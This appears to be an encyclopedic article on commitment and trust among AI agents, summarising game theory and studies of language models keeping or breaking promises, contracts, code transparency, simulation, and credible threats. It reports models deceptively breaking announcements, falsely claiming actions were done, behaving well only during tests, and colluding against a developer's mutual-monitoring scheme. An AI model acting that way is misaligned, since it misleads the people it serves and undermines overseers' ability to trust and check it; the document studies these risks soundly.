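# Commitment and trust as a risk factor in multi-agent AI systems

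## What commitment and trust mean, and why AI agents' promises are hard to believe

Commitment and trust is a risk factor in multi-agent AI systems, in which several AI agents act and respond to one another. An AI agent is software that carries out a task for a person or organisation, called its principal, by taking its own actions, such as placing orders or negotiating a price. Agents can often gain from trading or dividing up work, but only if each can rely on the others to do their part. If they cannot, they tend to forgo the gain. Finding a way to bind themselves creates a different danger, because whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable.

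The name of the risk factor comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. The report has 44 authors from universities and AI companies, who do not necessarily agree with every claim. It describes three ways multi-agent systems fail: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, when agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: commitment and trust, information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics (feedback loops among systems that adapt to one another), emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack) and multi-agent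 security.

The paper's overview has a one-line summary of commitment and trust, which covers only the mutual gains that agents lose when they cannot form credible commitments or reputations. The full treatment in section 3.5 (pages 33 to 36) also covers the dangers of commitment itself, including extortion and mistaken commitments that nobody can withdraw. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of 19 February 2025, has a more complete summary than the overview, adding that actors may use commitments for malicious purposes.

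### Commitment, credibility and cheap talk

Hammond and colleagues say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or leaves the actor significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when the other parties believe the actor will follow through. A commitment can lack credibility, as when a seller locks money in an account that no buyer can inspect. People can also believe a promise that has no commitment behind it, as the victims of a fraudster do.

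Cheap talk is an announcement that the speaker can make or break without penalty. The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses a model of two states to explain why it often fails to persuade. State A decides how much disputed territory to seize, and state B then gives way or fights. A does not know how willing B is to fight, so Fearon lets B first announce what it would fight for. If A seized less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined however willing it really was to fight, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. The risk of war is therefore the same as it would be without any communication. Fearon notes exceptions, chiefly announcements that leave the announcer worse off for making them and dealings that recur often enough to support a reputation. Cheap talk also works when interests coincide. Two hunters who can catch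 a stag only together have good reason to believe each other's "I will hunt the stag", because each does best by keeping to it if the other does.

An agent can commit to doing something the other party wants, which is a promise, or something the other party wants to avoid, which is a threat. Hammond and colleagues mention both strategic incentives and incompetence as reasons why an actor may fail to carry out its part of a plan, so either can be a source of distrust. The two problems need different remedies, because a penalty can change an agent's incentives but cannot give it an ability it lacks.

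Commitments vary in several ways. A hard commitment removes options, as when an invading army burns its boats, while a soft one only attaches a penalty to some of them. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, but a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent. A commitment may also be unconditional or depend on what others do. This last distinction matters most for cooperation, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. If the first player commits unconditionally to cooperating, the second does better by defecting, because it gets 1.5 instead of 1. If the first commits to cooperating only when the second does, the second gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

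Conditional commitments are usually harder to construct, because they bind the actor to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. When enough parties make them, they can function as a contract. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to giving its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to be good at making conditional commitments, since software can act on complicated conditions, and they expect there to be incentives to build such agents. For instance, an AI system could commit to erasing private information that another party reveals to it, which no person can reliably do.

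### A purchase between two agents

In a simple example, a buyer's agent must pay 10 in advance for data worth 16 to it, and delivery costs the seller's agent 6. If the seller delivers, the buyer gains 6 and the seller gains 4. If the seller takes the money and defaults, the buyer loses 10 and the seller gains 10. If they don't trade, neither gains or loses anything.

Once the seller has the money, it gains 10 by defaulting and 4 by delivering. A buyer that foresees this will not pay, and the two forgo a joint gain of 10. The seller's promise to deliver does not help, because a seller planning to default would make the same promise. If *p* is the probability of delivery, the buyer's expected gain from paying is 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 10/16, or 0.625. This threshold is the price divided by the value of the data, so a buyer with a thin margin needs a very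 reliable seller.

If the seller puts down a deposit of *d* that it forfeits by defaulting, default leaves it with 10 − *d*, and delivery becomes its better choice once *d* exceeds 6. The deposit has to exceed only the cost the seller would save by not delivering, so it can be smaller than the price. Such a deposit is a soft commitment, and it is credible only if the buyer can verify that the deposit exists and that someone will enforce the forfeit.

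The deposit affects only the seller's motives. Suppose the seller fully intends to deliver, but its software can retrieve the data only half the time. The probability of delivery is then 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the buyer should still refuse unless it would receive the forfeited deposit. If the buyer receives a deposit of 7 after a default, its loss falls from 10 to 3, and the probability of delivery it needs falls to one third. The deposit then insures the buyer but doesn't make the seller more reliable.

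### Why AI agents begin with little trust

The prospect of future business can take the place of a deposit. A seller that would lose more than 6 in later profits by defaulting has reason to deliver. Much everyday trust among people and firms depends on this prospect, which is what AI agents most obviously lack. In their discussion of "Inefficient Outcomes", Hammond and colleagues point out that deployers can run agents remotely and easily create or destroy them, and that the agents may be able to persuade, deceive and hide what they do. They conclude that such agents may, by default, earn little trust from humans or other agents.

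In the data sale, an operator could delete the agent that defaulted and offer the same service the next day under another name. Buyers could then no longer punish the default by taking their business elsewhere. Copying makes the problem worse, because duplicating a software agent costs little and a buyer cannot easily tell whether it is dealing with the agent that has the good record, a copy with different instructions, or something else. The paper warns that agents of this kind could cause economic inefficiency, political problems and other social damage if they become common, but it does not estimate how much.

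Even when people have good assurances about an agent's day-to-day performance, a high-stakes situation may put extreme pressure on it to defect. For example, a hundred honest small sales are little evidence that a seller will honor one in which defaulting would save it a thousand times as much.

Their example is the hypothesis that Germany's concern about Russia's rising power was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia could have credibly committed to not expanding its influence, the two might have avoided conflict. Because it could not, Germany had fewer alternatives to fighting. The reasoning goes back to Fearon, who asks why rational states fight even though war is costly and there should therefore nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer. He finds essentially two reasons. Either states have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent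 it, or they cannot commit to keeping the settlement. Powell (2006) classed a third possible reason, stakes that the parties cannot divide, as a commitment problem too.

A shift in power can prevent a bargain that would leave both sides better off than war. Suppose a declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today and a 40% chance in ten years, and each side would lose a tenth of the value at stake by fighting. Fighting today is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the declining state and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to its rival, so both would prefer any lasting division that gives the declining state between 0.6 and 0.8. In ten years, however, the rival can force the declining state to accept only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and nothing the rival promises today prevents that. If the later period counts for more than about 57% of the total value, the declining state does better by fighting now, even if the rival offers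 it everything until then.

Hammond and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, and historians would have to judge whether it describes Germany in 1914. Fearon uses the July crisis to illustrate misrepresentation. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not tolerate threats against Serbia or military action. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that some "blustering" from St Petersburg was certain. If the hypothesis and Fearon's account are both right, Russia could not convince Germany of its restraint or its resolve.

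### What language models do with promises that cost nothing

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested how often AI agents keep their promises when nothing enforces them. Vincent Conitzer co-wrote both this paper and the earlier Hammond report. Nine large language models played six standard games in groups of three, four and five. In the diner's dilemma, players split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In the public goods game, they contribute tokens to a pool that grows by half and is then divided equally among all players. In the tragedy of the commons, each player catches up to five fish from a lake that collapses if the total exceeds three per player. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player gives up a small gain. In the El Farol bar game, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half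 the players go. In the weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward.

Each model was given the rules, its own public announcement and the others' announcements, and then chose its real action in private. The researchers instructed it to maximise its payout and set no penalty for deviating from its announcement. They wrote the announcements themselves and tested every distinct combination, so all models faced the same opportunities.

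On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size hardly affected it. Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by who gained, assuming everyone else kept their announcements. In about 29% of all scenarios, the model raised its own payoff without harming the group, and in about 16% it gained at the group's expense. In about 3% it made a sacrifice that helped the group, and in about 9% its deviation helped neither. Roughly four in five deviations were thus profitable for the model. Models took a profitable deviation that harmed nobody in 72.9% of the cases that offered one, and a profitable but harmful one in 38.4%.

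Deviations classed as harmless can still do harm when several agents make them at once. Suppose three fishers each announce a catch of two from a lake that can bear nine. If one takes five instead, the total is nine, so the deviation counts as harmless. If all three reason this way, they take fifteen, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

The team also had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. In 49.6% of cases, the model that broke its announcement never mentioned it in its reasoning. In only 16.3% did the model openly acknowledge breaking a promise or reason strategically about it. The rate of omission varied widely, from about 19% for Qwen3-235B to about 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this behaviour looks more like unreflective payoff-seeking than deliberate deception. The finding is suggestive at best, since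 the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and some providers filter what their models show.

The larger weakness is that the announcements were assigned. A model has little reason to treat a statement it never made as its own promise. Because the researchers used every combination, many announcements were also ones that no sensible agent would make or keep. In the paper's own worked example, a fisher who is assigned an announcement of two fish destroys the lake by taking two. Taking only one saves the lake but counts as breaking a promise.

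In July 2026 the same group removed this weakness in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which five agents played the same games for ten rounds and wrote their own announcements. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, and after every round it rated how much it trusted the others. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

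| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

No model is consistently honest or dishonest. The pattern partly fits the theory of cheap talk. In the weakest-link game, where an agent does best by matching what the others do, Claude kept every announcement and GPT-5.2 kept most of them. In the diner's dilemma, where ordering the expensive dish always leaves an agent better off, GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of its announcements. Llama's record in the commons and the public goods game fits the theory less well. Across these groups, in about four in five of the broken announcements, the agent had recorded in its private plan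 that it intended to do something other than what it announced. That is a stronger sign of deliberate deception than anything in the April study, although the prompt invited deception by asking separately what the agent would do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, and they warn against reading their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

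Keeping one's word was also separate from cooperating. The Llama agents in the diner's dilemma announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which earned them almost the full cooperative payoff of 3 each. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, they first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5 as they learned to predict each other, but neither had committed to ordering the cheap dish, and their payoff stayed at 2 throughout.

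When different models were mixed in the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round against the Claude agents' 2.62, apparently because Llama acted on announcements that the Claude agents did not intend to honour. Shi and colleagues describe Llama as systematically exploited, but their appendix reports that two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents came out 2.85 ahead. It is safer to conclude that models from different developers do not share an understanding of what an announcement means, and that the results of mixing them are hard to predict.

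All of these agents could have done what they announced. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) examined promises that the agent had no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it cannot keep a promise to remind the user about the rent tomorrow. The researchers sent 293 such requests to four small open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and were not told when the software would run again. The models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made a promise that nothing could carry out, and in 8.7% they reported an action as already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of responses, though it also served as the judge. Comparison with human labels suggests that the automated checker flagged too many responses, and Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at no less than 31.5%.

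A deposit would not have helped these users, because the models had nothing to gain by failing. A few sentences telling the models what their software could and could not do reduced the failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. When deciding whether to rely on an agent, it therefore helps to check what the agent can do before considering its incentives.

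## Ways to make an AI agent's promise believable

An agent that can keep a promise still has to convince others that it will. They have reason to believe it if an outside party can enforce a contract, if the agent's code is open to inspection, if secure hardware can erase what the agent learned, or if the agent has a reputation to lose. Each of these methods depends on something the other party must be able to check.

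### Enforced contracts

Under an enforced contract, a court or a piece of software carries out the terms even if an agent no longer wants to comply. The parties need to know the terms and know that the enforcer will apply them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such contracts help language models in a board game called CT-Bench.

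Two players cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip left over, but scores nothing if it doesn't get there. In the main version, players cannot swap chips, but one can promise to pay for the other's later moves in return for the same favour. Nothing enforces these "pay for partner" deals, so a player can accept its partner's help and then refuse to return it.

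Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Both players could reach the goal alone on 20 of the boards, neither could on another 20, and only the red player could on the remaining 40. Without a contract, the models failed to make 32% of the chip transfers they had promised. That figure includes cases where a player had run out of the right chips, so it overstates how often the models acted in bad faith.

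The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, with no chance to renegotiate later. They tried three types:

- A square-by-square contract lists who pays for which squares. Software transfers the chips automatically, and a player that cannot pay scores zero.
- A points contract states how many points each player will hand over on reaching the goal, which gives its partner a reason to help it get there. Software makes the transfer at the end.
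- A natural-language contract is simply the text of the negotiation. Another model, acting as judge, reads it at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

The table gives the percentage of promised payments each model failed to make without a contract, then the percentage of games in which both players reached the goal.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, square-by-square | Both finish, points | Both finish, natural language |
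|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 43 | 76 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 82 | 86 | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 95 | 94 | 99 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 65 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39 | 44 | 80 | 49 | 65 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94 | 26 | 68 | 28 | 29 |

Only the square-by-square contract helped much on average, raising the share of games that both players finished from 60% to 79%. Nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done badly without it. The contract reduced how much a partner had to trust Qwen-3-30B, but it did not make the model more trustworthy. Qwen-3-30B still broke 94% of the promises it made outside the contract.

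The natural-language contract did the most harm on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players reached the goal in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the square-by-square contract. The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so poor enforcement was not the cause. Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player. The models often made further deals to fill the gap under the square-by-square contract. They proposed half as many under the natural-language contract, and when they refused a deal, they usually reasoned that the contract already met their needs. Even a well-enforced contract can therefore leave agents worse off if they overestimate what it covers.

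On boards where only the red player could finish alone, the square-by-square contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In just 6% of these games, both players did better than they could have alone, so a stronger player that calculated well would often have had little reason to sign. Under the points contract, this happened in 10% of games. That contract also modestly reduced the share of promises broken by players that controlled the last squares before the goal and no longer needed their partners, from 30% to 21%.

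Enforcement in CT-Bench is free, immediate and almost faultless, because software can check whether a chip has moved. A contract for good legal advice or careful research would be much harder to enforce. The six models are also well behind the current frontier, and five of them played each board only once under each condition. Earlier experiments studied contracts (Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) and voluntary commitment (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) among agents that learn by trial and error. In the work on contracts, agents typically bargained over a single number in a fixed contract, whereas the CT-Bench models wrote their own terms.

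### Programs that read each other

Agents may not need an enforcer if each can read the code that will decide the other's action. The standard test case is again the prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) doubles the payoffs given earlier, so each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner loses 1. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who choose separately both defect and get 0.

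In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program reads the other's code before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

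Requiring an exact match is fragile because a single extra space would make both programs defect, and two companies that wrote their agents independently would never produce identical text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

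When two of these programs meet, both cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is not obvious, because each program seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, and about 95% of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked at their talks guessed that both searches would fail. The reason they succeed is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If there were a short proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This implication follows from the code alone, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, a short proof does exist, and the programs find it and cooperate.

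The same reasoning works against a more generous program, one that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, because a proof of mutual defection is self-fulfilling in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues have since shown, in a computer-checked proof, that the cautious program defects against the generous one, which cooperates.

The cautious program also cooperates with many programs unlike itself, if their cooperation is easy to verify. It may not cooperate with a cooperative program whose code is badly tangled. Searching through all possible proofs would take far too long in practice, but Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could instead check a proof that someone has already written.

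*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this general kind. The researchers first showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. The opponent never varied in this test, so predicting a program that reacts to its opponent's code would be harder.

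In a second experiment, agents running on the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches and could revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs analysed their opponent's code mainly in the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents then drifted towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves, so their cooperation probably came more from repeated play than from readable code. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, either honest or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable, so readable code did not drive out deception. In another game, where agents collected coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both.

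These programs are also much easier to predict than the models that wrote them. A reader can trace each branch of a short program, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of weights that contain no readable rules. A model could avoid this problem by writing a short program and letting it act in the model's place. The other party would then have to verify that the program it read is the one that will run, and that the model cannot override it.

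### Simulation and the limits of transparency

Another way to predict an agent is to run a copy of it and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If the company has told it to steal, Alice loses her savings and the company gains $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

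If Alice always paid for the test, the company would never steal and she would be wasting her money. In the cooperative equilibrium, each side therefore randomises. The company steals with a probability of 7%, which makes Alice's expected loss from trusting it blindly ($100,000 × 0.07) equal to the cost of the test. Alice tests five times in six, so the company can expect $25,000 from theft ($150,000 × 1/6), no more than it would earn honestly. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. A cheaper test would reduce theft in proportion without changing how often Alice tests. In another equilibrium, the company would probably steal and Alice walks away without testing.

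Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, if distrust of one agent is the only obstacle to an outcome both sides prefer, letting the other side simulate that agent makes such an outcome possible, provided the simulation uses few enough resources. Simulation can also hurt both sides. In one of their examples, two partners could run a profitable business, and the first would then protect its share of the profits with a password. If the second can simulate the first, it can learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business. The harm comes from lost privacy, and a similar problem could arise for any agent that holds secrets for its principal.

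The positive result assumes that the simulation reveals the agent's actual choice, even if the agent chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and Sauerberg, 2024) shows that the benefit to both sides can disappear if the simulation reveals only the probabilities. In Alice's case, the company could set the probability of theft just below 20%. Her expected gain from hiring the AI would then be positive but close to zero, so she would not pay for the test. This matters for language models, which often choose their outputs partly at random. The paper also shows that such a simulation can still help in some cases, for example when Alice can decide how much money to entrust to the AI.

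In practice, the company might also supply a fake copy or change the agent after the test. An agent that can tell a simulation from the real thing could behave well only during tests.

Even when transparency works as intended, it may support cooperation that outsiders do not want. Suppose a developer relies on two AI agents to report each other's misconduct. If each is tempted to report the other but both would do better if neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against the developer. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs, varying how much each could learn about its opponent on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). A program cooperated when it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

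Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals reflected how their opponents behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy programs are very different from language models. If the result carries over, developers should limit what agents can learn about one another when they want the agents to check on each other, and let them learn more when they want them to trade.

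### Commitments to forget

Hammond and colleagues say that AI systems can commit to erasing private information. This would be useful in selling information, where a buyer wants to inspect it before paying but has no need to pay after seeing it. An agent would solve this problem if it could inspect the information, decide whether to buy it and verifiably forget it.

Software alone cannot make an agent's promise to delete information believable, because whoever runs the agent can usually keep a copy of everything it receives. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The hardware produces a cryptographic certificate of the code running there. A seller can check that this code deletes the information if the buyer declines it, before sending the information in encrypted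 form. The paper cites tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which such protection slowed computation by no more than 7%.

The commitment is therefore only as reliable as the hardware and the deletion code. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected environments by observing timing and patterns of memory access. The certificate also does not cover copies that exist elsewhere. The agent's decision to buy or refuse reveals something about what it saw. Schlegel and Sun's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment with agents that forget. Hammond and colleagues' claim is plausible for an agent that runs in secure hardware and receives the information only there, but it does not hold for AI agents in general.

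Forgetting also does not always help the other party. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a customer can buy a product from the same shop on each of two days. The shop does not know how much the customer values the product, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A shop that remembers the first day charges 0.3, then doubles the price for a customer who bought. Some customers anticipate this and do not buy on the first day, so the shop earns 0.45 on average. A shop that credibly forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. However, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. The customer loses more than the shop gains, so the commitment makes the two of them worse off in total.

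### Reputation, identifiers and monitoring

Hammond and colleagues prefer to build trust through shared rules and institutions rather than through commitment devices that anyone could misuse. They propose giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can look up its record, as buyers do with sellers in online marketplaces. They accept that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats. But it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards, so they expect reputation to favour cooperation over coercion in many cases.

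One of Schlegel and Sun's examples weakens the argument about cost. A criminal gang demands money from a different business each day. The owners think the gang might be reckless enough to kill anyone who refuses, so they all pay, and the gang never has to kill anyone. A gang can thus have a fearsome reputation without carrying out its threats, if victims already find them plausible. The risk of punishment is a stronger safeguard, but only if someone can identify the culprit and act.

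Identifiers are also less effective when operators can copy and rename agents. In the data sale described earlier, the seller saves 6 by defaulting. If it can return under a new name, its reputation deters it only if registering the name and losing profit while that name earns trust would together cost more than 6. Free identifiers would therefore add little unless buyers were suspicious of every newcomer, which would also penalise honest ones. Linking each identifier to a legally responsible person or company would be more effective, because the operator would keep its bad record even after renaming an agent.

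To deal with copies, an identifier would also need to specify the agent's model and instructions, and other parties would need a way to verify that these had not changed. Even then, it would be unclear after an update how much of the old record still applied.

Someone must also observe what agents do, which could reveal private information. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for monitoring that preserves privacy. For example, some methods can compute on data while it stays encrypted, and cryptographic proofs could confirm that an answer came from the model an operator claims to use. Such a proof would expose an operator that had secretly switched models, but it could not show that the original model was trustworthy.

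The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, an announcement dated 2 September 2026, summarises recommendations from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They include standard agent identifiers and model registries, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and systems for reporting incidents. The memo also recommends using liability, insurance and purchasing standards to encourage responsible behaviour. Liability applies most directly to the renaming problem, because an operator who deletes an agent would still owe compensation for the harm it did.

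## How the power to commit serves threats, extortion and brinkmanship

The devices that make an agent's promises believable do the same for its threats. Suppose one agent, the threatener, demands 30 from another and threatens to inflict harm worth 100 if the victim refuses. Once the victim has refused, the threatener would lose 10 by inflicting the harm and gain nothing, so it does better to walk away. A victim that understands this will see that the threat is empty and refuse.

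Now suppose the threatener sets up a device that inflicts the harm automatically if the victim refuses. The victim would lose 30 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it pays, and the threatener avoids the loss of 10 from carrying out the threat. The threat can work even if the device might not act. If harm follows a refusal with probability *q*, the victim loses 100*q* on average by refusing, so it does better to pay when *q* is above 0.3.

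### Threatening a risk instead of a certainty

The economist Thomas Schelling derives a general version of this minimum in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). He notes that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. If threats never failed, a threatener could threaten as much harm as it liked. But threats can fail, because the victim may not receive the message, may be unable to comply, may have already bound itself, or may fear the harm less than the threatener supposed.

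A threatener who would lose only 10 if the harm occurred has little reason to threaten less than certain harm. That changes if the harm would hurt both sides badly, as a nuclear war would. Suppose the threatener would lose 500, and one threat in ten fails whatever the value of *q*, the probability that harm follows a failed threat. A threat of certain harm then gains 30 nine times in ten and loses 500 the tenth time, for an average loss of 23. If *q* is 0.31, the threatener gains 11.5 on average. The threatener does best with the smallest risk that still persuades the victim. Schelling acknowledges that a fixed failure rate is a special assumption, since threats of smaller risks would probably fail more often if victims differ in how much they fear the harm.

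Brinkmanship applies this reasoning to disasters that nobody would choose deliberately. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates to a dangerous speed and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out the window. The driver would not crash on purpose, but speeding creates a real chance of a crash. That risk begins before the hitchhiker has had time to comply, so the driver may kill them both even though the threat would have worked. If the car were perfectly safe up to 60 miles an hour and certain to skid at 60, the driver would have no usable threat, because reaching 60 would mean crashing on purpose.

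People control such risks badly. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, argues that human emotions can also bring chance into bargaining, in ways that the rational account does not predict. An AI agent could in principle set the probability at exactly 0.31, which Schelling's driver cannot do. The victim would still need a way to check the device, for example by inspecting its code.

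### Ransomware, weapons and other uses

Every threat includes a promise to leave the victim alone if it pays. If the demand is 30 and the harm is 100, a victim that refuses expects to lose 100*q*, where *q* is the probability that harm follows refusal. A victim that pays expects to lose 30 + 100*s*, where *s* is the probability that harm follows payment. The victim therefore pays only when *q* − *s* exceeds 0.3. If the threatener would do the harm either way, the victim has no reason to pay.

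Hammond and colleagues' example of ransomware depends on this promise. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for restoring them. The harm has already happened and will last unless the attacker reverses it, so *q* is 1 and the attacker doesn't need a believable threat. But once the attacker has the 30, it gains nothing by restoring the files and may lose 10 through effort and risk of detection. A victim that expects to be cheated won't pay, but it will if the attacker can convince it that restoration is more than 30% likely.

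An escrow service that released the ransom only after the files opened would let a victim pay without having to trust the attacker. The same service would protect an honest buyer of data. A victim whose files were already encrypted would be better off, losing 30 instead of 100. But the attacker would make a profit of 20 from each victim and so have more reason to attack the next one.

Hammond and colleagues also expect coercion with AI-controlled weapons to become more frequent if the weapons make threats credible even when the demands are complicated. A tripwire can trigger punishment when an army crosses a border, while software could trigger it when a state breaches any of a long list of conditions on its troops, trade or research. A threatener could then enforce demands that were previously too complicated to back with force.

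An agent can also use a commitment to shift risks or costs onto others. For instance, a trading agent could lock away its reserves so that its partners have to cover its losses or let a shared venture fail. In other cases, the commitment harms the agent that makes it. An agent that binds itself to cooperate whatever happens invites others to exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

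### Who gains from being able to commit

Such mistakes are avoidable, and game theory suggests that a careful agent generally benefits from being able to commit. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) study games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other sees it and chooses its best reply. They prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as when both players choose at the same time, roughly because the leader can always commit to what it would have done anyway. Hammond and colleagues cite this result and work by Letchford and colleagues (2013) to support their view that commitment empowers the agent that makes it.

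The result covers only the leader's payoff. In the example, the device raises the threatener's payoff from 0 to 30 and lowers the victim's from 0 to −30, so their combined payoff remains 0. If some threats fail, their combined payoff is negative on average. The result also assumes one leader and a follower that sees the commitment, so it does not cover cases where both sides can bind themselves.

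A victim can also use the power to commit to defend itself. If the victim has visibly bound itself to refuse, a threatener that goes ahead loses 10 and collects nothing, so it does better to leave the victim alone. The table shows the outcomes, with the victim's result first.

| | Threatener not bound | Threatener bound to punish refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not bound | 0, 0 | −30, 30 |
| Victim bound to refuse | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |

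The defence works only if the threatener sees it in time. If the threatener does not know that the victim has bound itself, doing so never helps the victim and may increase its loss by 70. The threatener has a stronger reason to gamble than the victim does. When it cannot see what the victim has done, committing to the threat gains it 30 if the victim is unbound and loses it 10 if the victim is bound. It therefore expects to gain by committing unless it thinks the victim is more than 75% likely to have bound itself.

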